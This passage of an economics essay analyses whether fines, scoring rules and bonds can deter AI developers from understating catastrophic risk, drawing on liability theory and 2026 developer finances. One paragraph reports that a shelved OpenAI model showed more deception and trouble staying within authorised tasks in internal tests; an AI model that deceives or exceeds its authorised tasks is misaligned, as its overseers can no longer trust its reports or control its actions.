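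A closer parallel to the transfer of old wells to small operators would be a large AI developer licensing its model to a thinly funded startup that takes on the riskiest uses. An independent startup is not an affiliate of the developer, so SB 53 would not add the developer's revenue to the startup's.

These studies also show the theory's limits. In the simplest version of Shavell's model, a firm with almost nothing to lose takes almost no care. The companies Ohlrogge studied were close to ruin, and their violations rose by half. That is a serious increase, but the companies did not come close to abandoning care. Ohlrogge cites interviews in which about half of plant managers said they felt a moral duty to obey the rules. Some AI developers' staff presumably feel such a duty too, and more strongly when the danger is mass death.

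### Whether such firms tell the truth

All of this research measures what firms did. No field study appears to have tested whether companies that could not pay for a disaster understate the danger of one, so the claim that judgment-proof developers will write misleading risk reports rests on theory.

The closest evidence concerns financial fraud. Arlen and Carney found in 1992 that managers commit more securities fraud when their companies are close to insolvency, even though they risk prison. Ohlrogge explains this as a "last period" problem, in which a manager who expects to lose the job anyway may risk a lie that could save the company. The same could happen at an AI developer that needs one more successful release to raise money. The explanation applies much less to a prosperous developer, and it depends on managers' fear for their jobs more than on any cap on what the company could pay.

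The pollution studies offer a little indirect evidence about honest reporting, because they rely partly on what the polluters reported. Under the Clean Water Act, each facility measures its own discharges and sends the results to the regulator. Inspectors visited the facilities in Ohlrogge's sample only about once every 2.4 years, so many of the extra violations must have come to light because failing companies reported them. These companies had good reason to be honest, since the usual fines were small and employees could go to prison for knowingly filing false figures. If some lied anyway, the true increase in violations was larger than 50%.

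Dishonest reporting would bias the Apex results in the opposite direction. Companies also report their own toxic releases, and the ruling made some of those releases more expensive to admit. A firm that hid them would look cleaner in the data, but only for the chemicals the ruling covered. Slides by Hsu, a researcher on the national study, list omitted toxic releases among the issues the researchers tested. The fall in share and bond prices, at least, does not depend on the companies' own figures.

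Even if firms reported their discharges honestly, that would be weak evidence that AI developers will report risks honestly, because an inspector who doubts a discharge figure can take a sample from the same pipe.

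## When an understated risk report pays

Nobody can take a sample of a catastrophe that has not happened, so a developer can often understate the chance of one with little fear of exposure. Whether that pays depends on four quantities:

- G is the *gain from understating*, the difference in the developer's value between reporting a risk too low without anyone finding out and reporting it honestly.
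- q is the *detection probability*, the chance that someone proves the report false while a court or regulator can still impose and collect a penalty.
- F is the penalty.
- A is the developer's *reachable assets*, meaning what a court or regulator could actually collect when payment falls due. This may be much less than the company's market value today.

A developer that lies gains G and pays a penalty with probability q. Because of the cap that Shavell described, that penalty is the smaller of F and A, written min(F, A). If the developer cares only about money and average outcomes, it has no reason to lie when

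q × min(F, A) ≥ G.

In the earlier example, the developer stood to gain $50 million by understating risk and had $300 million that a fine could take. No fine was large enough to deter it when the chance of detection was one in ten. If that chance rose to one in six, a fine of $300 million would be just enough.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives a similar condition for audited reports, except that a developer caught filing a false report also loses the gain from it. In the example, this would lower the penalty needed from $500 million to $450 million. The paper also accounts for the cost of preparing each report. An honest risk report may take months of testing that a false one can skip, and the penalty then has to outweigh that saving as well.

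### Why honesty is cheaper to enforce than safety

The honesty condition requires the penalty to match the gain from understating the risk divided by the detection probability, G/q. The harm from a catastrophe is not part of this condition, and G/q may be far smaller than that harm. In the earlier example of a $1,000 billion catastrophe, a developer under strict liability needed $500 billion in assets before it would spend $5 billion on halving a 2% risk. If understating that risk earns the developer $4 billion and the detection probability is 20%, a $20 billion penalty removes the profit, and a developer with $100 billion in assets can pay it.

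Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, compare fining a firm for storing chemicals in a substandard tank with fining it only if the tank ruptures. Most substandard tanks never rupture, so a fine for using one can be smaller than a fine for a rupture and deter just as well, which helps when firms have limited assets. A regulator can likewise punish a false risk report before anyone gets hurt.

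Polinsky and Shavell base the ideal fine on harm in their simplest case. If the authorities catch a fraction p of offenders and each offence does harm h, a fine of h/p makes offenders pay for the harm on average. People then commit the offence only when they gain more than others lose. That makes sense for conduct that is sometimes worthwhile, but a regulator presumably wants no false risk reports at all. For that purpose, the offender's gain matters more. Becker (1974) explains in *Crime and Punishment* that if deterrence were the only aim, the state could make conviction nearly certain and set the punishment just above that gain.

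Honest reports reduce danger only if somebody acts on them, for instance by delaying a release, and such actions cost the developer money. If regulators and investors ignored risk reports, G would be close to zero and developers could report honestly without losing money. The more strictly a regulator responds to a high risk estimate, the larger the penalty it needs to get developers to report one.

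### The limit on any financial penalty

The harshest possible financial penalty takes everything the firm has. Let V_H be the firm's value after an honest report and V_L its value if a lie succeeds. A liar ends up with V_L if nobody detects the lie and with nothing otherwise, or (1 − q)V_L on average. Lying therefore pays whenever

q < 1 − V_H/V_L.

This is the honesty condition again, where G is V_L − V_H and a court can collect all of V_L. Raising the fine above V_L has no further effect. If an honest report would leave the firm worth 5% less than a successful lie would, the detection probability has to be at least 5% to deter the lie. The table applies this condition to a firm that would be worth $100 billion if its lie succeeded. In the last column, a court can collect only half of that, perhaps because much of the firm's value lies in staff who would leave.

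| Value after an honest report | Detection probability needed if the penalty takes everything | Detection probability needed if a court can reach only half |
|---|---|---|
| $95bn | 5% | 10% |
| $50bn | 50% | 100% |
| $10bn | 90% | No probability is high enough |

In the bottom row of the last column, a firm would lie even if it were certain to be caught, because it would keep $50 billion by lying and only $10 billion by reporting honestly.

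A firm that is losing the race is the hardest to deter. Suppose two developers would each be worth $100 billion if their next model came out on time. The leader sells other products, so it would still be worth $95 billion if an honest report delayed the model. The other developer is running out of money and would be worth only $10 billion after such a delay. If the regulator detects one false report in five and takes everything from the liar, a firm that lies is worth $80 billion on average. That is $15 billion less than the leader would be worth if it reported honestly, but eight times what the struggling firm would be worth. Arlen and Carney found that managers commit more securities fraud close to insolvency, which fits this pattern.

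A leader can end up in the same position if its own model turns out to be very dangerous. Fixing a minor flaw might take a month, but a serious one might force the firm to rebuild the model while competitors take its customers. Financial penalties are therefore weakest when the risk is greatest, because the firm loses more by reporting honestly and the probability of detection has to be higher to deter it from understating the risk.

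A sense of duty or concern for reputation can still lead a struggling firm to report honestly, but a larger fine on the company strengthens neither motive.

### Raising fines when detection is rare

Catching offenders costs the state more than collecting fines. In an essay first published in 1968, Becker showed that if offenders care only about average outcomes, the state can halve the probability of conviction and double the fine without changing the expected penalty, and so save money on police and courts. Taken to its limit, the argument supports very rare convictions with enormous fines.

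This remedy stops working once the required fine exceeds the offender's reachable assets. Suppose a false report earns a developer $2 billion and the regulator can collect at most $50 billion from the developer. If the detection probability is 20%, a fine of $10 billion is enough. At 4%, the fine has to be $50 billion, which is all the regulator can collect. At 2%, it would have to be $100 billion, and the regulator could collect only half of it. Fines can therefore work only if the detection probability is at least G/A, the gain divided by the reachable assets, which is 4% here. Below that, only better detection, more reachable assets or a smaller gain would help.

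Becker wrote that fines alone cannot suffice whenever the harm exceeds the offender's resources, and that the state must then add prison or other punishments. For false reports, fines become insufficient when G/q exceeds those resources. A rich developer may therefore be unable to pay for a catastrophe but still have enough money for the threat of a fine to keep its reports honest.

Ruinous fines have drawbacks even when firms could pay them. Becker notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. A court might demand overwhelming proof before wiping out a large company over a disputed probability, so raising F could lower q. Penalties should also often rise with the harm, as Polinsky and Shavell explain, so that people who do offend choose the lesser offence. If the fine for any understatement takes everything a developer has, a developer that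 understates its risk may as well report one in a million as one in a thousand.

A regulator might not need to set fines high enough to bankrupt every firm. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (1991) finds that when wealth varies, the best fine is generally less than the wealth of the richest people. If a regulator checks reports often enough to deter a poorly funded developer from lying, a fine well below a richer developer's total assets will also keep that developer honest, provided both gain the same from lying.

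Mistakes weaken penalties for false reports, just as they weaken a negligence rule. Suppose a regulator examines one report in five and the penalty is $10 billion. If the examinations are always accurate, a developer that lies pays $2 billion more on average than an honest one. If examiners clear 20% of the liars and condemn 10% of the honest developers, the difference falls to $1.4 billion. Wrongful findings are a particular danger when reports state probabilities. If a developer honestly puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a thousand and the catastrophe then happens, a court may find it hard to believe that the developer was just unlucky.

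### Defendants who escape and defendants who cannot pay

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan say that defendants "disappear" when nobody can identify them, the cause of the harm is hard to prove, or the time limit for suing runs out. Larger penalties can make up for the chance that a defendant disappears, but not for a judgment-proof defendant's lack of money. When a defendant might disappear and is also judgment-proof, expected liability has the same form as the left side of the honesty condition.

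Evidence that an AI developer lied in its risk report may be hard to find, even though the company's name is on the report. Consider two developers that would each gain $1 billion from a false report. The first has $100 billion in assets that a fine can reach and a 2% chance of being caught, so a fine of $50 billion would keep it honest. The second has only $5 billion in such assets and a 10% chance of being caught, so deterring it would take a fine of $10 billion, twice what it could pay. Although the second developer is five times as likely to be caught, raising the fine beyond what it can pay would not deter it. The regulator would have to double either the probability of detection or the assets that a fine can reach.

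If nobody can detect a profitable lie, penalties cannot deter it, even if the developer has unlimited assets. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) derives the smallest penalties that make truthful reporting the best choice and proves that no finite penalty is enough when the lie is undetectable. The insurer then has to improve its checks, stop accepting that report, or tolerate the lie. An AI regulator could likewise refuse risk figures below one in a thousand if nobody could test them, but a developer with a safer model would then be unable to report its lower risk.

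### Lower penalties for those who come forward

Tax offices and environmental agencies are often more lenient with people who report their own violations. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how lenient they should be. Suppose an authority examines people with probability p and fines each violator it finds an amount s. Violators who stay silent expect to pay p × s, so if the authority charges those who confess that amount or slightly less, violators have no reason to stay silent. With a 10% chance of examination and a $20 billion fine, someone who confesses should pay $2 billion.

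The discount does not encourage more violations, because violators already expected to pay $2 billion on average. But it saves the authority the cost of examining those who confess. Kaplow and Shavell reserve the maximum penalty, which may be the violator's entire wealth, for people who hide their violations.

For an AI developer, the delays and restrictions that follow an honest report of high risk work like the smaller payment. The developer will report honestly only if they cost it no more than q × min(F, A). If at most $100 billion can be collected and the detection probability is 5%, that limit is $5 billion. The cap on penalties for lying therefore also limits how strictly a regulator can respond to an honest report before lying becomes the better choice. The regulator could respond more mildly, but then developers would have less reason to make their models safe.

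Kaplow and Shavell extend their model to violations of different severity and find that people who admit the worst violations need the least checking. Suppose an honest report of high risk costs a developer $10 billion, a report of medium risk costs $5 billion and a report of low risk costs nothing. A developer caught lying loses everything it has, $100 billion. A high-risk developer that reports medium risk saves $5 billion but risks its remaining $95 billion, so the regulator has to examine 5.3% of medium-risk reports to deter the lie. If the developer reports low risk, it saves $10 billion but risks $100 billion, so the regulator has to examine 10% of low-risk reports. The regulator need not examine high-risk reports, since nobody gains by overstating the danger.

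These rates assume that an examination always uncovers the truth. If examinations exposed only half of the liars, the regulator would have to examine twice as many reports. The rate of exposure for AI models is unknown, but a regulator with few staff should still spend most of their time on the reassuring reports.

In practice, many people do not report their own violations. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the discounts for self-reporting are often too small, that some violators underestimate the penalty or do not realise they broke a rule, and that others know they are unlikely to get caught. The last reason is especially troubling for AI because a developer knows whether damaging test results exist and who has seen them, while a regulator can at best estimate how often it catches liars in general. If the average probability of detection is 10%, some firms may know that theirs is 1%.

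### Payments that score a stated probability

If developers report the probability of a harmful event, a regulator could charge them based on how well their reports match what happens, without proving that anyone lied. A *scoring rule* is a formula for such payments. Under a well-designed rule, a developer expects to pay least if it reports the probability it believes. But when the event is rare and the developer's assets are limited, a false report may cost only slightly more than an honest one.

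Take a developer that believes the chance of a catastrophe is 1%, reports 0.1% and can lose at most $100 billion. Under a *quadratic score*, also called a Brier score, it pays K(1 − r)² if the catastrophe happens and Kr² if it does not, where r is the reported probability and K sets the scale. The largest possible payment is K, so K can be at most $100 billion. If the developer believes the probability is b, its expected payment is

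K[b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r²] = K[b(1 − b) + (r − b)²].

The report affects only the last term, so a false report costs K(r − b)² more than an honest one. Here that is $100 billion × 0.009², or about $8 million.

A *logarithmic score* is harsher on developers that give a very low probability to something that then happens. The developer pays −K ln(r) after a catastrophe and −K ln(1 − r) otherwise, where ln is the natural logarithm. The payment after a catastrophe grows without limit as r approaches zero, so a regulator has to set a lowest allowed report. If that is 0.1%, the largest payment is 6.91K, and K can be at most about $14.5 billion. The expected cost of the false report is then

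K[b ln(b/r) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b)/(1 − r))].

With b at 1% and r at 0.1%, the expression in brackets is 0.0141, and the false report costs about $204 million.

| | Honest report of 1% | False report of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic: payment after a catastrophe | $98.0bn | $99.8bn |
| Quadratic: payment otherwise | $10m | $0.1m |
| Quadratic: expected payment | $990m | $998m |
| Logarithmic: payment after a catastrophe | $66.7bn | $100bn |
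| Logarithmic: payment otherwise | $145m | $14m |
| Logarithmic: expected payment | $811m | $1,014m |

Even $204 million is only about 0.2% of the developer's assets, and the developer might willingly pay that to bring a major release forward. Lowering the smallest allowed report to 0.01% would force the regulator to shrink K, cutting the cost of the same lie to $153 million. Other formulas could do somewhat better, but not by much. To keep truly safe developers honest, a rule must charge less for a low report when no catastrophe happens. The lie can therefore cost extra only after a catastrophe, so with a 1% chance of catastrophe and $100 billion in assets, its expected cost is at most $1 billion.

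The incentive to report honestly can be weak even for common events. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) studies institutions that report how likely transactions are to be illicit. They have reason to understate their suspicions because honest reports trigger investigations and reveal information to competitors. In the paper's example, understating lowers an institution's expected credit under a quadratic score by only about 1.4%, from 2.39 units to 2.357.

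### Penalties that fall due after a catastrophe

The $8 million and $204 million assume that the developer would otherwise keep its assets after a catastrophe. Under strict liability, it would lose all of them to victims' claims, whatever it had reported. Its choice would then depend only on what it pays if there is no catastrophe, and under both formulas it pays less if it reports the lower figure. The false report would therefore save it about $10 million under the quadratic score and $130 million under the logarithmic one.

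An ordinary fine for lying has the same weakness if nobody can prove the lie until a catastrophe happens. Once a developer has lost all its assets to damages, it can't pay the fine, so it loses no more by lying than by being honest. A fine can deter lying more under a negligence rule, because a careful and honest developer would owe no damages and would keep assets that it could lose by lying.

Such a fine would do little to deter even a developer that kept its money. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1%, the detection probability is at most 1%, and lying pays whenever it brings in more than 1% of the reachable assets. The worst catastrophes might leave no court to hear the case. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan also note that a firm can be solvent when it acts and insolvent by the time the harm appears or a court decides the case. Most American states let creditors pursue the former shareholders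 of a dissolved company for its debts, but only for a short time.

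## What developers could pay and what they gain by staying ahead

Whether a fine can keep an AI developer honest depends on how much the developer could pay and how much it would gain from a false report. For the leading developers, both amounts have grown enormously since 2025.

### Surviving a $20 billion liability

In December 2025, Trout asked whether each of the main developers could survive a court order to pay $20 billion. He chose that figure because it is about the most commercial insurers will cover for a single company. The largest policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear plants, pay out a few billion dollars each, but some companies hold several.

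Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid, since each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Trout thought the same payment order could well bankrupt many of the startups. Mistral, a French company that lets anyone download many of its models, had revenue of about $30 million a year and a valuation of about $6 billion. OpenAI probably lacked the cash, so its survival would have depended on whether its investors put in more money or tried to withdraw theirs. Anthropic had revenue of only about $2 billion a year, but Trout considered it the most likely of the smaller startups to raise the money.

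xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did better in the test because Musk was the richest person in the world. It also controlled a supercomputer with 200,000 chips, worth about $4 billion if xAI owned them. But limited liability means that Musk would not have had to pay xAI's debts, so his wealth would have helped victims only if he chose to rescue the company.

Trout concluded, to his own surprise, that judgment-proofness was not the industry's main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman and Musk would behave much differently if their companies, OpenAI and xAI, had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. That may be right, but the $20 billion figure is based on what insurers will cover and doesn't measure how much harm an AI model could do. A company that could pay only $20 billion would leave victims to bear 98% of the losses from a $1 trillion catastrophe.

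### Anthropic's share offering

Trout's figures for the startups are now badly out of date. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. The shares opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), and closed the day at just over $97 (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The closing price implies a market value of about $1.7 trillion, since a price of $78 would have valued the company at about $1.4 trillion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*).

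Anthropic's offering raised about $81 billion. The company already had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on its prospectus. The total is more than $200 billion, before subtracting expenses and any proceeds that went to existing shareholders who sold. Anthropic could pay Trout's $20 billion about ten times over.

Anthropic also reported a loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but that figure makes the company look poorer than it is. Mowshowitz explains that most of the loss arose because Anthropic's share price rose and it had to revalue notes that convert into shares, which used no cash. The business itself roughly breaks even. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million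 in the second.

The company's commitments to suppliers do more to reduce what it could pay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that by early November, Anthropic had committed to $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, much of it for computing power. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that it expected to pay for computing. In October, its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year, so the $895.4 billion equals about 11 years of revenue at that rate.

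OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027 and publishes much less about its finances. The website The State of AI put its latest valuation at $852 billion in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that xAI now belongs to Musk's rocket company SpaceX and that Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Victims of an xAI model could collect from SpaceX only if SpaceX itself were liable, and owning xAI would not normally make it liable.

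| Developer | Trout's figures, mostly from 2025 | Figures from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Valuation $60bn, revenue $2bn a year | Market value $1.7tn, revenue $81bn a year |
| OpenAI | Valuation $300bn, revenue $3.7bn in 2024 | Valuation $852bn |
| xAI | Valuation $80bn, revenue $100m a year | Part of SpaceX, which sought a valuation of about $1.75tn |

### What a catastrophe could cost

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) compares possible AI disasters with Hurricane Katrina, which caused about $125 billion in damage, and COVID-19, which cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. Friedman argues that no AI company could pay for harm on this scale by itself. Anthropic now has enough cash to cover damage as large as Katrina's, but the COVID-19 estimate is about nine times the company's market value.

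Insurers couldn't fill a gap that large. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. Companies list risks broadly in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast. But Trout's figures support it. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion in assets beyond what they owe. That would cover about 7% of the cost of COVID-19, and the insurers also need it for house fires, car crashes and hurricanes.

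Developers' insurance does not always fully cover even ordinary claims. Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

### Why market value overstates what a court could collect

A company's market value is what investors think its future profits are worth, and a catastrophe could wipe out most of those profits. Share prices can drop sharply on much milder news. In early November 2026, fear of stricter AI regulation after the midterm elections helped push the Nasdaq index down 5.5% in a week. Some news outlets had expected Anthropic to list at $2 trillion, but the top of its price range valued it at $1.4 trillion.

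An accident at one company could also hurt its rivals. Trout describes how the 1979 Three Mile Island accident damaged the whole American nuclear industry. After Fukushima in 2011, Japan shut nearly all its reactors for years, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. If an AI catastrophe had a similar effect, the developer responsible would struggle to raise money, and the rivals that might have bought its assets would be in trouble too.

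Victims would have to share whatever remained with other creditors. Suppose Anthropic failed with $200 billion in cash, victims had claims of $1,000 billion and suppliers claimed $500 billion for broken computing contracts. If all the claims ranked equally, the victims would receive $133 billion, or about 13 cents for each dollar of harm. They would get less if some lenders had collateral, because those lenders would be paid first. The suppliers could reduce their losses by renting the computers to others, unless the catastrophe had also destroyed demand for them. Sellers adds that Anthropic has promised to cover other parties' losses without an upper limit, through uncapped indemnities, so those parties might also claim a share.

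Know-how is even harder to collect. Trout points out that much of a startup's value lies in its algorithms, its brand and its employees' skills. Even if a court orders a company to sell its software, it can't make the engineers stay, and California does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. When OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman in 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to quit. A developer's best model might also be worthless to a buyer if it had just caused a catastrophe.

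A healthy developer can pay much more before a catastrophe than after one. If a regulator caught Anthropic filing a false report and fined it $300 billion, the company could probably raise the money by borrowing or selling new shares, since investors would still expect large profits. After a catastrophe, the same company might be unable to pay $100 billion.

### A government rescue

Owners may also expect the government to save their company. Trout calls this *charity hazard* and thinks it requires a disaster large enough to prompt an emergency response and an industry that the government considers essential. AI could meet both conditions. The government might give the company money, pay the victims itself, clean up the damage or offer the company favourable loans and contracts.

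A rescue weakens the owners' incentives only if it leaves them better off than bankruptcy would. If the government takes over the company and cancels its shares, the owners still lose their whole investment. Trout notes that the companies responsible for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill seem to have received quite limited public help, although they relied on the government's emergency services. He also expects a rescue to be less likely if the public is angry enough to demand harsh regulation.

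Anthropic can't count on friendly treatment from the government. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology after the company refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses. But its stock market listing may have made a government rescue more likely, because many more investors now stand to lose money if it fails. Before the listing, Senator Elizabeth Warren warned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that going public could bring risk into the financial system.

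### A race in which care slows you down

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a level of care, s, between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e, called "enmity", measures how much the team minds losing.

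Suppose the teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by an amount d. If the leader takes care s, the runner-up can overtake it by taking slightly less care than s − d, for an expected payoff of about s − d. If the runner-up accepts defeat, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as

s ≤ d/e.

The leader takes as much care as it can without inviting a challenge, so it chooses a level of care equal to its lead divided by the teams' enmity (d/e), or full care if d/e is more than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the winner's AI has a 20% chance of being safe. If the teams minded losing half as much, making the enmity 0.5, the chance would be 40%.

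Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because the best two are then likely to be closer in ability. The paper also finds that the danger rises when teams know more about each other's abilities. This counts against detailed public risk reports, because a report on what a model can do also helps rivals judge how far ahead its developer is.

Every team in this model suffers fully from a disaster, and the teams still cut corners, so none of the danger comes from judgment-proofness. But limited liability can make the race worse. An enmity of 1 means that a team finds losing the race as bad as a disaster. This is financially true for the shareholders of a startup that would go bankrupt in either case, since their shares would be worth nothing.

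The model assumes one race with one winner, but today several developers sell competing AI systems, and one that falls behind can catch up. Still, developers often talk as if the prize were much larger than next year's sales. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic has put its potential market at $30 trillion. A company about to sell shares has a strong incentive to make that number large, but executives who believe the market will be even a small fraction of that size will be reluctant to fall behind. Anthropic's chief executive accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives can lead to a race to the bottom that makes AI's risks worse.

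Trout notes that competition rewards some safety work, since a developer whose chatbot stops inventing facts can win customers from its rivals. But preventing a rare catastrophe wins few customers, and a startup that is losing money may fail long before one happens. He cites reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing their models.

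### What six weeks are worth

Suppose an honest report would delay a developer's next model by six weeks. Anthropic first put its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, a figure later amended to $16.96 billion. At either rate, it takes in about $7.8 billion in six weeks.

A delay would cost only part of this, because the company would keep selling its existing models. If a tenth of its sales went to competitors for six weeks, it would lose about $0.8 billion. Its costs would not fall much, because it has already committed to pay for so much computing power.

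Even $0.8 billion is far more than the fines in the state laws. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns California's maximum penalty for one violation in about eight minutes:

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time Anthropic needs to take in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1m | 8 minutes |
| New York, repeat violation | $3m | 23 minutes |
| European Union, 3% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6bn | $138m | 18 hours |
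| European Union, 3% of a year's revenue at the October 2026 rate | $2.4bn | 13 days |

California's penalty applies to each violation, so a series of false statements could cost more. But the state would have to prove about 780 violations for the penalties to reach $0.8 billion. The European fine could be a much stronger deterrent once it reflects Anthropic's recent growth. A fine of $2.4 billion would cancel a gain of $0.8 billion if the chance of detection were at least one in three.

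The delay could cost much more if it also damaged the company's long-term position. At a market value of $1.7 trillion, a fall of only 1% would cost Anthropic's shareholders about $17 billion, more than twice the company's revenue for the six weeks. Anthropic's recent results give a rough idea of what falling behind can cost. Its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing and blames partly on stronger competition from OpenAI. Traders on prediction markets lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value by about 4% on the news, or about $70 billion, even though they already knew that the company had been through a difficult period.

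A delay also matters more when competitors are close behind. A developer that is six months ahead can wait six weeks and still be first, but one that is two weeks ahead will lose its lead. Two developers with identical finances may therefore differ greatly in how much they gain by hiding the same risk.

### Delays that developers chose

Developers sometimes accept delays that no law requires. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of whether it behaved as its developers intended (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released an improved model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

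On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and make the model's behaviour more reliable. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened that day, a gain of about $120 billion on a value of $1.7 trillion.

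If investors reward caution, an honest report might raise a company's value, making a penalty unnecessary. But one morning's trading is weak evidence that they do. Nolan reports that there were rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, so some investors may have been buying because the company's models seemed more capable. In his essay, Amodei also proposed laws that would slow down both Anthropic and its competitors. Investors might react quite differently if a regulator stopped only Anthropic.

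Amodei also writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He has an obvious interest in presenting Anthropic this way, and Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus played down how much the company would sacrifice for safety. But Anthropic's managers have unusual freedom to make such choices. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. Its founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, so impatient investors would find it hard to overrule them.

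These two delays show that developers do not always put speed first. They are weaker evidence that developers would report honestly if a report could lead to a delay they didn't control. OpenAI and Anthropic each decided how long to wait, and both could present the decision as responsible. A company whose tests showed a danger that might take a year to fix would face a much harder choice.

### Three kinds of developer

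The same penalty for a false report would affect a rich conglomerate, a listed AI developer and a small laboratory very differently. Under the honesty condition, a fine can deter a developer from understating risk only if the chance of detection is at least the gain from understating divided by the developer's reachable assets. The table uses illustrative figures for a regulator that catches the lie before any catastrophe. The listed developer's assets are roughly Anthropic's cash after its offering. This developer appears twice because the cost of a delay is so uncertain.

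| Developer | Reachable assets | Gain from understating | Lowest chance of detection at which a fine can work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich conglomerate | $300bn | $5bn | 1.7% |
| Listed developer that would lose some sales | $200bn | $2bn | 1% |
| Listed developer that would lose 4% of its market value | $200bn | $70bn | 35% |
| Small laboratory | $1bn | $3bn | No chance is high enough |

A conglomerate such as Google or Meta should be the easiest of the three to deter, because it can pay a very large fine and its advertising business keeps earning money while an AI model's release is delayed. That could change if Google, for example, came to believe that a rival's AI would take over its main business, because it would then have much more than $5 billion to gain from hiding a risk.

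A regulator could deter the listed developer from a lie worth $2 billion by setting the fine at $100 billion, even if it caught only one in fifty false reports. No current law allows a fine close to that. The statutory maximums are far below what developers this rich could pay, and lawmakers could raise them without changing limited liability. If the developer had $70 billion to gain, even a $200 billion fine would deter lying only if the regulator caught more than a third of false reports. The developer could probably pay more than $200 billion by selling shares, and a larger fine would lower the necessary detection rate somewhat.

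The small laboratory might be valued at $6 billion and expect an honest report to cut that to $3 billion, because nervous investors would stay out of its next funding round. A court could collect perhaps $1 billion. Even if the laboratory were certain to be caught, its owners would be $2 billion better off lying.

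## Posted bonds and escrowed capital

A fine is worth little if the developer has spent its money by the time a court imposes it. A regulator can avoid that problem by requiring the developer to post a *bond* before it releases its model. A bond is money or a guarantee that a company provides in advance and forfeits if it breaks a stated condition. American building contractors have had to post bonds for federal work since 1935, and coal companies post them to guarantee that they will restore the land they mine.

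GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by the US government's auditors, describes how coal bonds work:

1. The company submits a plan for mining the site and restoring it afterwards.
2. The regulator, usually a state agency, estimates what it would cost to do the restoration itself and sets the bond at that amount.
3. The company deposits cash or other assets, or hands over a guarantee, and may then start mining.
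4. The regulator inspects the mine and changes the amount if the plan or the costs change.
5. The company restores the land and shows that the new vegetation has lasted five years, or ten in dry areas.
6. If the company succeeds, it gets the bond back. If it fails, the regulator takes the money and does the work.

An AI developer could post a similar bond for its risk report. The regulator would set the amount before the developer released a model, and a bank or other independent trustee would hold the money. If a court found the report false, the developer would forfeit this *honesty bond*. Otherwise it would get the money back with interest after a fixed period, perhaps three years. A *damage bond* would instead pay victims if the model caused harm, even if the developer had reported the risk honestly.

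### Why a developer's own money does not raise the ceiling

A developer with $200 billion that puts $100 billion into escrow still has only $200 billion to lose. The escrow affects who receives that $100 billion and whether it is still there when someone claims it.

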